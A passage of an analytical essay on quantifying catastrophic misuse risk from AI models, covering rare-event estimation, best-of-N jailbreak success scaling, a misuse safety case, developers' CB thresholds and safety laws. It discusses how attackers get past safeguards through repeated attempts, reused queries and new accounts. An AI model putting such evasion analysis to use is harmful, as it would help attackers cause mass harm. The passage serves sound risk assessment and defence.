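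Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If there are two equally likely kinds of harmful answer and the altered model almost never gives the second, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. When the second kind does appear, its correction factor is so large that the estimate can jump far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and put more of their effort into partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

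### From queries to attackers

Multiplying even an exact failure rate by the total number of queries would overestimate the number of failures, because few queries are malicious. Suppose a system receives a billion queries a day, one in a million is malicious, and the safeguards miss one malicious query in 1,000. The safeguards would then fail once a day, but applying the 1 in 1,000 rate to all the queries would give an estimate of a million failures a day.

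Testing ordinary queries can make safeguards look more reliable than they are. If one query in a million is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, so finding no failures would provide almost no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

Repeated attempts by one person are also correlated, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model these differences with a beta distribution, under which the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is small if many requests are almost certain to fail every time.

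Suppose half of a set of harmful requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts each. If every request had the same chance of success, only 0.1% would remain unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts. With an α of 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, 20% would remain unsuccessful. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12 percentage points.

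Correlation between failures can also increase the danger. Someone who finds a query that gets past the safeguards may reuse it or share it, so a single weakness can cause thousands of failures.

Developers can also close accounts. If each malicious query has a 0.1% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker with one account has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing it. If the account were never closed, 1,000 queries would give the attacker a 63% chance. An attacker who can open new accounts gets more tries, but opening each account takes time and may attract attention.

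A harmful answer is only one step of a pathway, so the number of harmful answers can be far higher than the number of serious attempts. But the number of harmful answers can also understate the danger if attackers benefit from answers that the developer's tests don't count as failures.

### A safety case for safeguards

To estimate the risk from misuse, a developer has to work out how the performance of its safeguards changes attackers' chances of success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is below some threshold. The one in this paper covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

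The developer first pays a red team, a group of skilled testers, to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given amount of time. The testers keep their accounts, but whenever the developer would have closed one, it adds the time needed to get a new account to that tester's total. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

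Experts then estimate the number of attempts a year, the damage per success, how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time. They estimate this growth both without AI and with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards delay progress with the assistant:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later, and some will have given up by then. The developer averages the chance of success over the times attackers are willing to spend, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage. Subtracting the risk without AI gives the uplift. (The printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve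 for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would give a negative uplift for any safeguard that worked at all.)

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, lasting three months on average. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.5 points with an unprotected assistant. The result depends on how much of their time attackers lose to the safeguards:

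| Assistant | Time lost to safeguards | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.06 | |
| Unprotected | 0% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Safeguarded | 50% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Safeguarded | 75% | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Safeguarded | 80% | 0.06 | 0 |

The safeguards in the last row fail regularly, but getting past them takes as much time as the assistant saves. A developer can therefore keep the uplift low without reducing the failure rate per query to 1 in a billion.

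A weakness discovered after release could suddenly make the safeguards much easier to evade. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing and to correct any problem within a month. In their example simulation, the safeguards stopped working completely, but the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers needed time to use the model's help. Taking a month to fix the problem would be too slow for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days.

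The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although AI may increase it, as in Righetti's main scenario. If attempts doubled in the 75% row, expected successes would rise to 0.15 a year and the uplift would rise sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.09. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false but think developers can make all of them cautious, though too much caution would cause false alarms.

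The safety case calculates the risk for only one pathway. For the others, it relies on experts' judgement that the assistant could not push the risk above the threshold through any one of them. If ten other pathways each added a fifth of the permitted risk, each would pass this test, but together they would add twice the permitted risk.

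## Developers' safety reports and legal thresholds: decisions taken pathway by pathway

When deciding whether to release a model, most AI developers check whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could seriously help an attacker. If it has, they strengthen its safeguards. They check each kind of threat separately. Developers rarely state a probability of catastrophic misuse when making these decisions, and the procedure doesn't require them to add up the risks from different threats.

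### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

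In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described high uncertainty about whether its best models had reached the threshold for known weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections for the same reason. In September, it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

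The doubts about CB-2 had begun by June, when Anthropic called its finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In February it had asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help such groups make new weapons, and had answered no. The answer for Mythos 5 might have been yes, but the CB-2 threshold is harder to reach because a model has to be able to replace rare experts. Two findings that a model falls short on new weapons may therefore mean different things.

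MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

OpenAI's High level, which its newest models meet, is similar to CB-1. The Critical level in its 2025 framework covers help that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The two companies' planned responses differ more than their definitions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI has committed to halt further development at the Critical level. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to propose ways for governments to detect the most worrying threats early.

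### Risk in words

A threshold describes what a model can do, so a developer still has to judge how much risk remains after its safeguards. In February Anthropic rated this risk as "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and low, "but with substantial uncertainty", for new ones. It cited the GovAI estimate as evidence that AI could make attacks materially more likely. It gave no probability of its own, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 1,000,000.

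Anthropic based its view of the risk from new weapons partly on multiplying the probabilities of three steps that a catastrophe would require: a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental release. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. This reasoning is correct for one programme, but the total risk also depends on the number of programmes. Anthropic itself cited credible evidence that some states run secret programmes, though these may not be seeking weapons as extreme as those it had in mind.

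For known weapons, Anthropic listed eight ways in which an attacker might get prolonged help from its better-protected models, and redacted one of them. It called most of the others rare, unlikely or very difficult. If each of the eight had a 5% chance of working for somebody in a given year, and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 34%. At 1% each, it would be 8%. Anthropic's overall rating could still be right, because an attacker who gets help can fail at any later stage, but judging each pathway unlikely on its own isn't enough to show that the rating is right.

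The eight also share Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which makes the company less worried about brief lapses in its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it would be less confident if a short exchange were enough. In that case, several of the eight would become more dangerous at the same time.

Anthropic's next report, in August, revealed a gap in its safeguards where contractors' chats had run without bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic issued its February risk rating during that period, and the published part of that report's section on exemptions didn't mention the contractors. Probably few of them, if any, wanted a weapon, so the gap may have added little risk. But the February rating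 didn't account for it, so the report's coverage was incomplete.

Outside reviewers can catch some of these weaknesses. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a different section of the February report, on AI that automates research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". This is a reason not to accept such ratings without seeing the argument, though it doesn't show that the chemical and biological ratings were wrong.

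### Twelve developers' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. Meta had published threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wanted to prevent, and xAI had set out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

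Stelling and colleagues called xAI's five steps the industry's leading practice and the only risk model any developer had published in its framework, but the steps cover only one pathway. No developer gave probabilities for its risk models, and hardly any described a process for finding kinds of risk that weren't already on its list.

The developers were also vague about what they would accept. None stated a tolerable risk in terms of both probability and severity. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through. Several defined the harm they want to prevent, but at very different levels:

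| Source | Level of harm |
|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, for new weapons | Consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |

These differences would matter a lot if developers added probabilities. On Clauset and Woodard's curve for terrorist attacks, a limit of 0.1% a year would be about 25 times as strict if it covered attacks that kill at least 100 people rather than at least 1,000.

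Low scores don't prove that a developer is careless. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promise, so their scores underrate developers that do more than they publish and overrate those that break their promises. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, and other specialists might weight the criteria differently. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the company's risk reports.

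### What the law asks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with their duties under the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code calls for both risk modelling (working out how harm could come about) and risk estimation. Jackson and colleagues point out that it requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those are. A regulator would therefore find it hard to reject a qualitative account for lacking an estimate of total risk.

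California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and to cover models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These figures set a minimum for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Because they apply to a single incident, the definition excludes a series of ten attacks that kill ten people each, even though the series kills 100 people in total.

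A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. The possible fines give developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, since a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 0.1% a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to have safety frameworks. Like the California law, it sets no limit on the total probability of catastrophe.

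### Ten passes

Suppose a regulator did set a limit, and allowed each pathway an annual risk of up to 0.1%. Ten independent pathways at that limit would have a combined risk of nearly 1% a year, or 9.5% over a decade. A developer could also get a pathway with a 0.5% risk past the limit by listing it as ten variants with 0.05% each, which would leave the total risk unchanged.

Risk can similarly add up across developers, because an attacker needs only one developer's safeguards to fail. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%.

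Developers often report their marginal risk, the risk they add to what other developers' models already make possible. Suppose the annual risk of an attack is 0.1% without AI, and that any one of five equally capable, unprotected models would raise it to 0.5%. Withdrawing one model would not lower the risk, because attackers could use another. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five together have added 0.4 percentage points.

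Anthropic avoids part of this problem by also reporting what it calls absolute risk, the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed the inclusion of both figures in the August edition. But neither figure is the actual total, because the marginal figure leaves out the risk from other developers and the absolute figure assumes that their safeguards are as good as Anthropic's.

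Anthropic argues in its policy that no company can control the total risk alone. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody reduces the risk. To address this, Anthropic recommends industry-wide standards and favours outside bodies that would enforce them.

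### A limit on the total

The main reason to limit the total is that the public is exposed to all the pathways and all the developers at once. A developer also can't evade a limit on the total by dividing pathways more finely, and can reduce risk where doing so has the fewest drawbacks. If one pathway has a risk of 0.15% that could be lowered only by blocking much useful medical research, the developer could leave it alone and reduce other risks further. Under a limit of 0.1% on each pathway, it would have to block the research even if the other pathways carried almost no risk.

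Stelling and colleagues give two further reasons for stating a tolerance openly, whether for one risk or for all of them. A developer that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that choice. An explicit figure also makes it obvious when the developer later relaxes its standard.

It is hard to show that anyone has met the limit. If ten pathways from the constructed model have fully shared errors, the total risk has a median of 0.1%, a mean of 0.27% and a 95th percentile of 1%. Under a limit of 0.2%, a developer with this evidence would pass if it reported the median and fail if it reported the mean. The regulator would have to specify the mean or a percentile, and even then the developer could assume a slightly lower attempt rate that nobody could disprove.

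### The case for thresholds

Capability thresholds avoid the least certain inputs to a risk estimate. A developer can test whether a model helps novices plan an attack without knowing how many people want to carry one out, and can do so before release, while there is still time to add safeguards.

Anthropic had poor evidence when it decided in 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. In a trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude models without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been from about 2.0 to 3.0, even if the 25% was exact. All the participants also made critical errors. Anthropic applied the stronger protections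 anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

Uncertainty leads to more protection under a rule of this kind, but it can lead to less under a limit on estimated risk if developers are free to choose optimistic inputs. Anthropic also says its thresholds led it to build better filters, though this is the company's assessment of its own policy.

Some dangers may call for a stricter rule. Jackson and colleagues compare proposals for "red lines" in AI with the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons outright rather than trying to keep their risks at a tolerable level. Setting a red line doesn't require estimating a probability, but someone still has to decide where to draw it.

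Safety thresholds depend on tests that can detect when a model crosses them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in one assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A model can also stay below every threshold and still make many pathways slightly easier. If it raised the success rate on each of twenty pathways by a fifth, each result might not look alarming on its own, but the total risk would also rise by a fifth.

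Developers could use both methods, with thresholds to trigger safeguards and a rough total to check whether the safeguards are enough. One way is to start with an acceptable total and divide it. Suppose society would accept a risk of 0.1% a year from AI-assisted attacks, and a regulator reserved 30% of that for pathways nobody had listed. Dividing the rest equally among ten pathways and five developers would leave each developer 0.0014% per pathway, or about 1 in 70,000 a year.

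No test could confirm a risk that small, so the figure wouldn't work as a pass mark, but it is more useful for finding claims that are too weak. For example, if a developer could say only that its risk on one pathway was probably below 1 in 1,000, that limit would be about 70 times its share.
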